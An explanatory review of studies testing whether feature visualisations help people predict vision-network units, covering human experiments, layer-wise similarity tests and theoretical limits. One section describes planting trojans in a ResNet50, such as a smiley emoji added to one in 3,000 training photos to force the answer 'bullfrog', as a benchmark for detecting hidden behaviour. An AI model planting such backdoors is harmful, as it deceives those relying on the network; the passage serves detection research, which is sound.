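Researchers have tested feature visualisations by asking people to predict how a unit will respond to photographs. People predict better with the visualisations than without them, but a few photographs that strongly activate the unit help as much or more. Most of the visualisations came from a procedure that combines smoothing with several other techniques, so the results do not show how much the smoothing contributed.

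### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment on units inside InceptionV1. Participants saw two photographs, one from each end of a unit's activation range, and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. In two of the three conditions, they also saw nine examples of strong activation and nine of weak activation. These examples were feature visualisations in one condition and photographs in the other. The third condition had no examples. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

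Ten people who knew convolutional networks took the first test, which covered 45 units. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic examples, 92% with photographs, and about half the time with no examples. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The team had included the photographs only as a baseline and was surprised by the result.

A second test with 23 people, 13 of them without expertise, varied the number and kind of examples. Experts did no better than non-experts. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the original comparison online with 130 people in each condition (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021). The margins in the table are two standard errors.

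| Setting | Synthetic examples | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 10 experts, nine strong and nine weak examples | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Laboratory, 23 people, nine strong and nine weak examples | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Laboratory, 23 people, one strong example | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online, 260 people, nine strong and nine weak examples | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

Photographs did better than synthetic images in every setting. With the full set of 18 examples, scores ranged from 84% to 92% for photographs and from 65% to 82% for synthetic images. The wider range for synthetic images makes the size of their benefit quite uncertain.

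The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because 50% is too low a baseline. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ran this kind of task but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range. Such photographs reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects, yet people were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could reject whichever photograph looked more like the weakly activating examples. Against a baseline of 60%, the online score of 65% would be a very small benefit, although Colin and colleagues tested different networks and used only photographs as examples.

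In the test with one strong example, people could not work by elimination because they had no weak examples to compare with. People who saw a single synthetic image still scored 64%, clearly above chance. Feature visualisations therefore contain information about the network that people can use.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Photographs that strongly activate a unit don't show which part of the picture matters. If a unit responds to feathers, its top photographs show birds, so they also contain beaks, claws and sky. A feature visualisation is supposed to isolate the feathers, so it should be especially useful for predicting how the unit will respond when someone hides part of a photograph.

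Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2021 on 18 units of InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, covering a different part of each with a square. They placed the square to make the unit's response as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Each of the five conditions had 50 participants, who answered 18 questions each.

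With no examples, people were right 60% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 67%, but photographs did equally well, as did photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. A mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images did no better, so there was no sign that the two kinds complement each other. The only significant differences were between having examples and having none. The two lead researchers knew the task thoroughly but scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants.

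The images add even less than the seven-point gain over no examples suggests. A person could score about 63% by ignoring the unit and always choosing the copy that left the main object most visible. The synthetic images added about four points to that.

The example photographs rarely had the same ImageNet label as the photograph in the question, so participants could rarely answer by matching categories. This makes the test stricter than the one in the MACO study, where every unit stood for a named class.

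### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the first task to nine networks, from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) to much larger and more recent models. They tested 84 randomly chosen units from each network online, with at least 63 participants per network. When the examples were photographs, people scored about 80% for all nine networks, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. Synthetic examples helped less than photographs for every network on which both were tested. The study did not test synthetic examples on vision transformers because the standard procedure gave no coherent images for those networks.

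Scores with synthetic examples tended to be lower for networks that classified ImageNet more accurately. Part of this decline may come from the visualisation method, because researchers had tuned most of its settings on GoogLeNet. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of a term that rewards differences between the nine images. They did not retune the smoothing, although Baust and colleagues had found that different networks need different amounts of it.

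The result most relevant to smoothing is that people given synthetic examples did much better on an adversarially trained ResNet50 than on the ordinary ResNet50, and significantly better than on any other network except GoogLeNet. With photographs as examples, most differences between networks were not significant. This suggests that the adversarially trained network's synthetic images were better, and that its units were not much easier to understand in general. Adversarially trained networks have less static in their gradients, so static that the standard method had not fully removed probably still degraded the ordinary network's images.

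The team also tried a slightly harder version of the task with ResNet50 and with a ResNet50 trained on image captions. Instead of the most extreme photographs, the questions used photographs from the 99th percentile of activation, along with correspondingly less extreme weakly activating ones. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Even so, accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic examples, and it also fell sharply with photographs as examples. This supports Geirhos and colleagues' objection that an extreme input is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour, and shows that the objection applies to extreme photographs too.

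### One procedure behind all the images

These three studies all used the implementation from *Feature Visualization*. Borowski and colleagues ran Lucid, the article's software library, with the settings given in the article, and the occlusion study made its images the same way. The nine-network study extended the code to other architectures and ran each search for at least 2,500 steps.

None of the three papers lists the coordinates or transformations separately, but the published settings imply the combination described earlier (Fourier coordinates with decorrelated colours, Adam and random transformations). The accuracies therefore apply to the whole procedure. Readers cannot tell from them how much the metric contributed, or whether plain pixel ascent, which none of the studies included, would have done worse.

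In Borowski and colleagues' study, the finished images activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When they stopped the search early, at the activation level of the photographs, the images had much less colour contrast and hardly any meaningful features. With this method, readable features appear only when the unit responds far more strongly than it does to any photograph.

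### Planted triggers

The studies so far tested units whose function nobody knew in advance, so a low score could mean that the image was poor or that the unit was hard to describe. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting trojans in a ResNet50 and testing whether synthetic images helped people discover them. A trojan is a planted behaviour that makes the network give a particular wrong answer when the image contains a particular trigger.

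For one trojan, they added a smiley emoji to one in every 3,000 training photographs and labelled those photographs "bullfrog". After two more passes through the training data, the network answered "bullfrog" for 95.8% of test photographs that contained the emoji. They planted 12 trojans in all:

| Trigger | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A pasted patch | Smiley emoji, answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
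| A style applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin, answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object already in the photograph | Fork, answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Because the trigger is known, this is a stronger test than visual appeal. Suppose the visualisation of the "bullfrog" score shows a beautiful frog. People would rate it highly, and it may well be faithful, since the network does respond to frogs. But it would not help anyone find the emoji. An ugly yellow smudge with two dark dots might, so it would score higher on the benchmark.

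People's confidence is not a reliable substitute for a known answer either. In a separate task, Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features of six vision transformers and rate their confidence. Participants were most confident about a model called DINOv2, but their descriptions of its features agreed less than those for any other model. DINOv2 also had the lowest score in a task where people clicked where a feature appears in a new photograph.

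Casper and colleagues compared seven existing methods. Four were forms of feature visualisation, which used either Fourier coordinates or a CPPN and maximised either the class score or units inside the network. A CPPN is a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, so the search adjusts that network's weights. If $x = G(z)$ is the image it draws from weights $z$, a small plain step changes the image by about

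$$\Delta x = \eta\, J J^\top g,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of $G$ at the current weights. This has the same form as the preconditioned step for fixed coordinates, but $J$ changes as the search proceeds. Comparing Fourier coordinates with a CPPN is therefore not a comparison of two fixed metrics.

Neither performed best. Across the 12 trojans, the best existing method on average was robust feature-level adversaries, which adjusts the internal activity of an image generator until the generator's output, pasted into photographs, makes the network give the target answer. Its prior is much stronger than a Fourier scaling, and is the kind that Fel and colleagues rejected. The benchmark shows that a strong prior can still help people find something true about a network.

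But the generator may not be the reason for the method's success. The method searched for a feature that works when pasted into photographs, as the patch triggers do, whereas the feature visualisations were whole images. The researchers also chose triggers that most people would recognise easily, which suits a generator trained to draw recognisable things. A method that favours recognisable shapes could do well here and still miss a fine pattern that the network relies on.

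Another problem with the visualisations of internal units was that the selection method could leave out the unit that would have revealed the trigger. The team doubled each unit's activation on ordinary test photographs and kept the ten units that raised the target class score the most. A unit that responds only to the emoji would have an activation of zero on photographs without it, so doubling that activation would not change the score.

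### What photographs cannot reveal

Defenders of feature visualisation can object that the prediction tasks favour photographs, since the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues addressed this objection by arguing that people mainly need explanations for natural inputs. A stronger argument for feature visualisation is that optimisation can find behaviour that no photograph in the dataset would reveal.

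Casper and colleagues make this argument for synthesis methods in general. Tools that rely on a dataset can only describe how a network responds to features in that dataset, and a user who has the data can check those responses directly. If no photograph in a collection contains the emoji, for example, the ones with the highest "bullfrog" scores will mostly show frogs, however large the collection is. The argument is weaker for the fork, because forks appear in ordinary photographs and could turn up among the strongest examples for "cicada".

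The argument is sound, but it shows only that synthetic images could reveal such behaviour. Casper and colleagues note that interpretability tools have found previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases. Synthesis methods did do better than saliency maps in their benchmark. The researchers gave 16 saliency methods photographs that already contained a trigger, and most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did.

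Strong smoothing also weakens the argument. Optimisation has the advantage that it can find images unlike those in the dataset, but a metric that imitates photographs steers the search towards images with similar statistics. The more closely it imitates them, the less the method adds to a collection of photographs. A soft, coarse trigger would still appear in the images, but one made of fine stripes might not.

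A synthetic image that seems to reveal a hidden behaviour needs a further check. Casper and colleagues warn that even a readable image may affect the network through a hidden pattern instead of the shape people see. If an image suggests a smiley, researchers can test this by drawing a new one, pasting it into photographs and checking whether the network's answers change. The curve-detector study ran a similar test with drawn curves.

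### No study has varied only the metric

The human study of MACO and Fourier coordinates by Fel and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the coordinates, but the transformations also differed. The occlusion test by Görgün and colleagues may isolate that effect better, if its images came from the setup in which both methods had the same noise and crops. The two methods scored almost the same in that test. However, even this test did not test the metric, because MACO constrains the image.

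Other recent work does not fill the gap. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an occlusion experiment on VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, but its design and number of participants (174) match those of the MACO study, so it is probably the same experiment. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people tried to identify what two units detect by looking at photographs that strongly activate them, without any synthetic images. The new tasks by Colin and colleagues use MACO images, but always together with nine photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature appears, so the scores cannot show what the synthetic image added.

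### An experiment that would isolate the metric

Researchers could use the occlusion task to answer this question if they varied only the images. For each unit, they would make images with the metrics from the two-way test described earlier: plain, Sobolev at several strengths, and one that imitates photographs. They would keep everything else the same, including the limit on L2 size, and use plain ascent with one rule for choosing the step length. One set of images would use no random transformations. A second set would use the same transformations under every metric, to test whether smoothing still helps when the search includes them.

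A better stopping rule would end every search at the same response, well above that of the strongest photograph, because Borowski and colleagues found hardly any meaningful features at the activation level of photographs. The researchers would then repeat the comparison with searches run until the gradient is close to zero.

Participants would see only strongly activating examples, so that they could not answer by elimination. One control group would see no images. Another would see images made with the same metric for the wrong unit, to measure how much people gain from the general look of the images. The units should come from inside the network, where they have no class names that could reveal the answer.

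The experiment would need about 1,400 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 63% and 68% accuracy. The 2021 occlusion study had 900, and answers from the same person or about the same unit are not fully independent, so it could easily have missed a difference of this size between synthetic images and photographs.

Planting triggers in the network would add questions with known answers. One trigger could be broad coloured blobs and another fine but visible stripes, chosen to work equally often on the network. If smoothing only removes a distraction, people should identify both triggers at least as often from smoothed images as from unsmoothed ones. If it also hides what the network uses, stronger smoothing should make the blobs easier to identify and the stripes harder. Patterns too faint for people to see would need a different test.

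## Does the network process these images as it processes photographs?

A synthetic image can raise the score for "cat" without activating the same intermediate units as a photograph of a cat. In the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, class images made with the standard Fourier method produce activations no closer to those of photographs of their own class than photographs of unrelated classes do. This counts against using the images to explain how the network recognises cats. However, the comparison lacks some controls, and a method could pass it just by producing realistic images.

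### Comparing activity layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues ran this comparison on the class scores of InceptionV1, because researchers know what each of those units should respond to. They generated images with the method from *Feature Visualization*, passed them back through the network and recorded the activations in each layer.

To compare two images, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank and then correlates the ranks, so only the order of the activations matters. If one image produces activations of 1, 2 and 5 and another produces 10, 20 and 50, the correlation is 1. Two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, led to the same conclusion.

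In each layer, they measured three average correlations:

- $r_{\text{same}}$, between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- $r_{\text{diff}}$, between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- $r_{\text{vis}}$, between a visualisation and photographs of its class

They then put the visualisations on a scale between the two baselines:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

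A cat visualisation scores 1 if it resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than an aeroplane photograph does.

The network has 138 layers, counting sub-layers, and the largest has 802,816 activations. Comparing every pair of images from different classes in the ImageNet validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so the team drew ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and computed only a fraction of the comparisons. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

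The score was roughly zero throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Some rise is expected, because the search maximises the class score, which the network computes from its last layers. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activity in late layers can come from different features in earlier ones.

A low score in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a picture can show a cat with unusual edges and textures. A low score in the middle layers would matter more. *Feature Visualization* describes units there that respond to parts of objects, and an image that explains how the network recognises cats should activate the units that respond to ears and paws in photographs.

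A reviewer asked whether any unfamiliar image would fail in the same way, so the team recomputed the baselines with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are about 10% to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

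That control compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, but the main test compares visualisations with ordinary photographs. Two pencil drawings of cats might produce very similar activity even if that activity differed from what a photograph of a cat produces. A closer control would compare ImageNet-V2 photographs with ImageNet photographs of the same class.

### How much difference should count against an image

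A maximising image is meant to be extreme, so it need not score 1. It should leave out the surroundings that photographs of a class often share, which would lower its score even if it showed the unit's preference perfectly. Stronger activations alone would not explain a low score, because multiplying every activation by ten leaves the ranks unchanged.

Suppose a tenth of a layer's activations depend on the class and another tenth on a typical background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes. Two aeroplane photographs match on both tenths, and everything else varies independently. If all the activations vary equally, $r_{\text{same}}$ is about 0.2 and $r_{\text{diff}}$ is about 0. A visualisation with a perfect aeroplane and no sky would have a correlation of about 0.1 with the photographs and a score of 0.5. So a score of 0.5 might not count against a visualisation, but a score near zero in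 the middle layers is hard to explain this way.

This result could have another explanation, because the test does not compare visualisations with photographs of a different class. Suppose that $r_{\text{same}}$ is 0.3 and $r_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.2. If cat visualisations have a correlation of 0.2 with cat photographs, they score zero. But if their correlation with aeroplane photographs is only 0.1, they distinguish cats from aeroplanes by the same margin, 0.1, as photographs do. Their unnatural style would have lowered both correlations equally. The three existing comparisons cannot rule this out, and the missing one would be easy to add.

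The correlation also depends on where features appear in the image. If a channel responds at 8 on the left and 1 on the right of one image, and at 1 and 8 in another, the rank correlation between them is −1, even though the channel detected the same feature in both. This affects photographs too, but photographers tend to centre their subject, while many visualisations scatter copies of it across the frame. Testing tiled pieces of real cat photographs would show how much of the gap comes from layout. If the tiles scored near 1, layout could not explain the gap.

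Some recent work on related problems offers stricter ways to set the standard. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025), which compares synthetic images with real ones, uses a definition with an explicit tolerance $\varepsilon$. A synthetic image $x_s$ passes if some real image $x_r$ satisfies

$$D\big(F^{(\ell)}(x_s),\,F^{(\ell)}(x_r)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every chosen layer } \ell,$$

where $F^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the activity in layer $\ell$ and $D$ measures distance. An image can satisfy a similar condition on the output alone and still fail this one. The definition asks for a single close match instead of a high average, which suits a visualisation that shows one of several things a unit detects. It leaves the choice of $\varepsilon$ to the researcher, but the spread among photographs of the same class would be a natural guide.

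*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines saliency maps. It tests whether the altered photographs used to score a map produce hidden activity like that of the original photograph, and whether the score depends on the internal features that supported the original prediction. One could test visualisations in a similar way by switching off the channels that matter most for cat photographs and measuring how far the response to the cat visualisation falls. A large fall would show that both rely on the same channels, which a correlation cannot establish.

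For class scores in InceptionV1, images from one procedure are probably a poor guide to the intermediate features that photographs activate. The results of Geirhos and colleagues support this conclusion, but not their broader one that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Units in early layers differ because few layers come before them, and the tests with drawn curves showed that at least one kind of early-layer visualisation predicts responses well. Geirhos and colleagues accept that other networks might give different results.

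### Whether another metric narrows the gap

The images that failed the test were already smoothed, using Fourier coordinates that imitate the frequency balance and colour correlations of photographs. A metric based on those statistics is therefore not enough to make the network process an image like a photograph. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with plain ascent or Sobolev gradients, so it is unclear whether smoothing narrowed the gap at all.

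Fel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They score an image's plausibility by its distance from photographs of the class in the network's intermediate layers, and they give scores for three sets of coordinates.

| Network | Pixels | Fourier | MACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,866 | 1,815 | 1,473 |
| ViT | 1,920 | 1,817 | 1,097 |
| ResNetV2 | 1,933 | 1,837 | 1,248 |

The pixel and Fourier images used the same ten transformations, so this is one of the fairest available comparisons of coordinates. Fourier coordinates reduced the distance by only 3% to 5%. The pixel method follows an earlier one that blurred the image at each step, so the pixel images may have been smoothed too.

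MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave at its average in photographs, reduced the distance by a further 19% to 40%, but it also used different transformations. Without transformations, its distance on FlexiViT was about 4% below that of Fourier coordinates, so fixing the strengths alone seems to reduce the distance only slightly.

These numbers cannot be converted into the score $s$ without the distance between two photographs of the same class on the same measure. Even MACO's 1,097 could be far from the value for photographs. The networks also differ. InceptionV1 is about as old as VGG, whose images lacked the excess high frequencies found with a vision transformer, so high frequencies may not be what separates InceptionV1's visualisations from photographs.

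In 2025, Görgün and colleagues compared how the layer just before ResNet50's output responded to photographs and synthetic images of five dog breeds. They plotted the activity with t-SNE, a method that places points with many coordinates on a plane and is designed to keep neighbours together. The photographs formed five separate clusters. The Fourier images gathered at a single point away from all of them, while VITAL's images fell in the middle of the correct clusters. t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably, so the plot cannot show how far the Fourier images are from the photographs.

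This seems to conflict with the rising similarity in InceptionV1's last layers. The difference may come from the network or the settings, since ResNet50 assigned only 21% of these Fourier images to the intended class. Images that the network misclassifies are unlikely to produce the intended class's activity in the late layers.

VITAL narrows the gap partly because it is designed to match the activations of photographs. Its images might still fail the layer-by-layer test, because its loss does not depend on where in a channel the activations occur. For example, if a photograph produces activations of (0, 2, 5) in a channel and the synthetic image produces (5, 0, 2), VITAL's loss is zero but the rank correlation is −0.5.

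Geirhos and colleagues asked researchers who propose new methods to run their test, but the main results for VITAL do not include it. No direct reply to their paper seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

### Realistic activity is not faithfulness

A method that returned photographs of the class would do well on this test, as it would on plausibility and FID, because those photographs score about 1 by definition. Geirhos and colleagues say photographs that strongly activate a unit would pass for the same reason. They call their test a necessary but not sufficient condition for a reliable method.

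They give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A visualisation of realistic cows on grass would pass the test, although the cows are irrelevant to the unit. A picture of grass alone would be more faithful, but it might score lower because it lacks the cow features found in the photographs. A prior that adds realistic context can therefore raise the score while making the explanation worse.

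A 2019 survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, warned that a powerful image prior can mislead. Matching hidden activity to that of photographs does not remove this risk, because the photographs are also a prior.

An image can activate the network as photographs do and still be hard to read. In the dog-breed comparison, images from DeepInversion fell in the correct clusters, but Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in them. Similarity inside the network, readability and faithfulness therefore each need a separate test.

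If a method fails, the best next step is to check which channels differ. Inactive background channels would be acceptable, and perhaps desirable. But if the channels that respond to ears and paws in photographs are inactive, the visualisation has reached a high class score through other channels.

### Predicting a unit from its maximum and minimum

An image could pass every test of internal similarity and still say little about how the unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues studied this problem mathematically. They represent a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image with $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a response between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation gives the user four things:

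$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max}),$$

the images with the lowest and highest responses, and the two responses. This is more than most users get, since a real search may miss both extremes.

The user then applies some rule $D$, called a decoder, which turns $\Phi(f)$ into a predicted response for every possible image. The decoder can be a formula or a person's judgement. Its error is the largest difference between the prediction and the true response:

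$$\max_x\, \big|\,f(x) - D(\Phi(f))(x)\,\big|.$$

A decoder that ignores the image and always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest response is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error if the user knows only that $f$ is a neural network. For every decoder and every network $f$, there is another network with the same $\Phi$ on which the decoder's error is at least half the range. The same holds for unrestricted functions, functions made of straight pieces, and functions that only rise or only fall.

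The paper also covers an easier task, predicting whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For all these classes of function, no decoder is guaranteed to get even this right for every image.

### Two units with the same visualisation

An example with one variable shows why. Let $x$ be the share of an image covered by fur, and consider a selective unit and a broad unit:

$$f_{\text{selective}}(x) = 0.2x + 1.6\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.5),$$
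$$f_{\text{broad}}(x) = 1.8x - 1.6\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.5).$$

Both respond least to an image without fur and most to one that is all fur, so their visualisations are identical.

| Share of fur, $x$ | Selective unit | Broad unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When an image is half fur, the selective unit hardly responds and the broad unit responds almost fully. Without further information, the best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 for both units. The proof's two functions have flat sections, so they differ by the full range at the midpoint.

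A different metric would not help here, because with only one variable every search follows the same line to the same endpoint. Better optimisation would not help either, because the result already assumes a perfect search. Geirhos and colleagues have also altered real networks so that the visualisations of a whole layer changed but ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. In one case it fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

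A record of the whole search would still distinguish the two units in the example, because the slope at the starting point, $x = 0$, is 0.2 for the selective unit and 1.8 for the broad one. A finished visualisation does not include that record.

### Functions that escape the result

A user who knows more about the function can predict it better. A constant function is completely predictable, and so is a straight line in one variable, because its two extremes determine the whole line. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the theorem is weaker, but it still shows that no user can be guaranteed an error below a quarter of the range.

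A known limit on how fast the response can change helps if the limit is low enough. In the fur example, if the slope cannot exceed 1, only the straight line $f(x) = x$ fits both extremes. If the slope can reach 2, the pair of functions from the proof is possible again and the guarantee is lost. Ordinary classifiers would need a high limit, since tiny changes to a photograph can change their classifications. The responses of adversarially trained networks change more slowly. This fits the finding that people predict these networks' units relatively well from synthetic images, although that could also be because the images contain less static.

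Weighted sums of several pixels depend on how the search limits the image. Take two units that look at two pixels:

$$f_1 = 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9.$$

If each pixel can range from 0 to 1, both units reach their maximum of 1 at $(1, 0)$ and their minimum of 0 at $(0, 1)$. When both pixels are bright, $f_1$ is 0.9 and $f_2$ is 0.1. Because the pixels are bounded, the search ends at a corner of the allowed range, and the location of that corner reveals the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

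Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make such units predictable. If the image's L2 size is limited but its individual pixels are not, the best image is proportional to the weights $w$, so the two units get different visualisations. If the limit uses a smoothed metric $M$, the best image is proportional to $M^{-1}w$. Someone who knows $M$ can undo the smoothing by multiplying the image by $M$, and the lowest and highest responses then determine the remaining constants. For a unit this simple, a known, invertible metric changes how the image looks but loses no information about the unit.

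Deep units are not weighted sums, but some may be closer to them than others. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people find more linear units easier to interpret, using 84 units of InceptionV1 from an earlier human study. They started from photographs that activated each unit strongly, optimised them further, and measured how much the gradient turned between steps. People did better on units whose gradients turned less during the first few steps, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation was weaker when the measure covered the whole optimisation, and a second measure, based on how far the optimisation path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues consider the evidence preliminary.

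### Trained units and ordinary photographs

The theorems concern the worst case. One of them covers "trained" networks, but it requires only that the network fit some dataset perfectly, and that dataset can be invented for the proof. It therefore does not cover networks trained on ImageNet in particular. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often training on real photographs produces such functions.

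People did well with synthetic examples in the study by Borowski and colleagues, which suggests that trained units are often easier to predict than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person's assumptions can happen to suit a particular unit, though the person cannot know in advance when they do.

Those participants judged photographs from the two ends of each unit's range, where the fur example is also easy. The selective and broad units differ most in the middle, and in a test on ResNet50 that used less extreme photographs, people's accuracy with synthetic examples fell almost to chance. An extreme image can be useful for learning which direction raises a unit's response. *Probing the Probes*, for instance, describes its synthetic images as showing exaggerated features of the target concepts. Such images are much less useful for learning how strongly the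 unit responds to an ordinary photograph.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), which studies language models, proposes linking each concept to a range of a neuron's activation rather than to the whole neuron. The method centres each range on the neuron's mean activation for that concept and uses the standard deviation to set the width. In an image classifier, for example, a unit's activation might be 10 ± 2 for dogs and 4 ± 1 for lorries. If the ranges extended two standard deviations either side of the mean, activations from 6 to 14 would indicate dogs, and those from 2 to 6 would indicate lorries.

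A synthetic image that drives the same unit to 100 is outside both ranges. It may look like a dog, but it does not show that a response of 4 usually means a lorry. A method would have to target a chosen level of activation instead of the maximum to show that. Stopping the standard search early is not enough, since Borowski and colleagues found hardly any meaningful features in the images it produces at the activation level of photographs.
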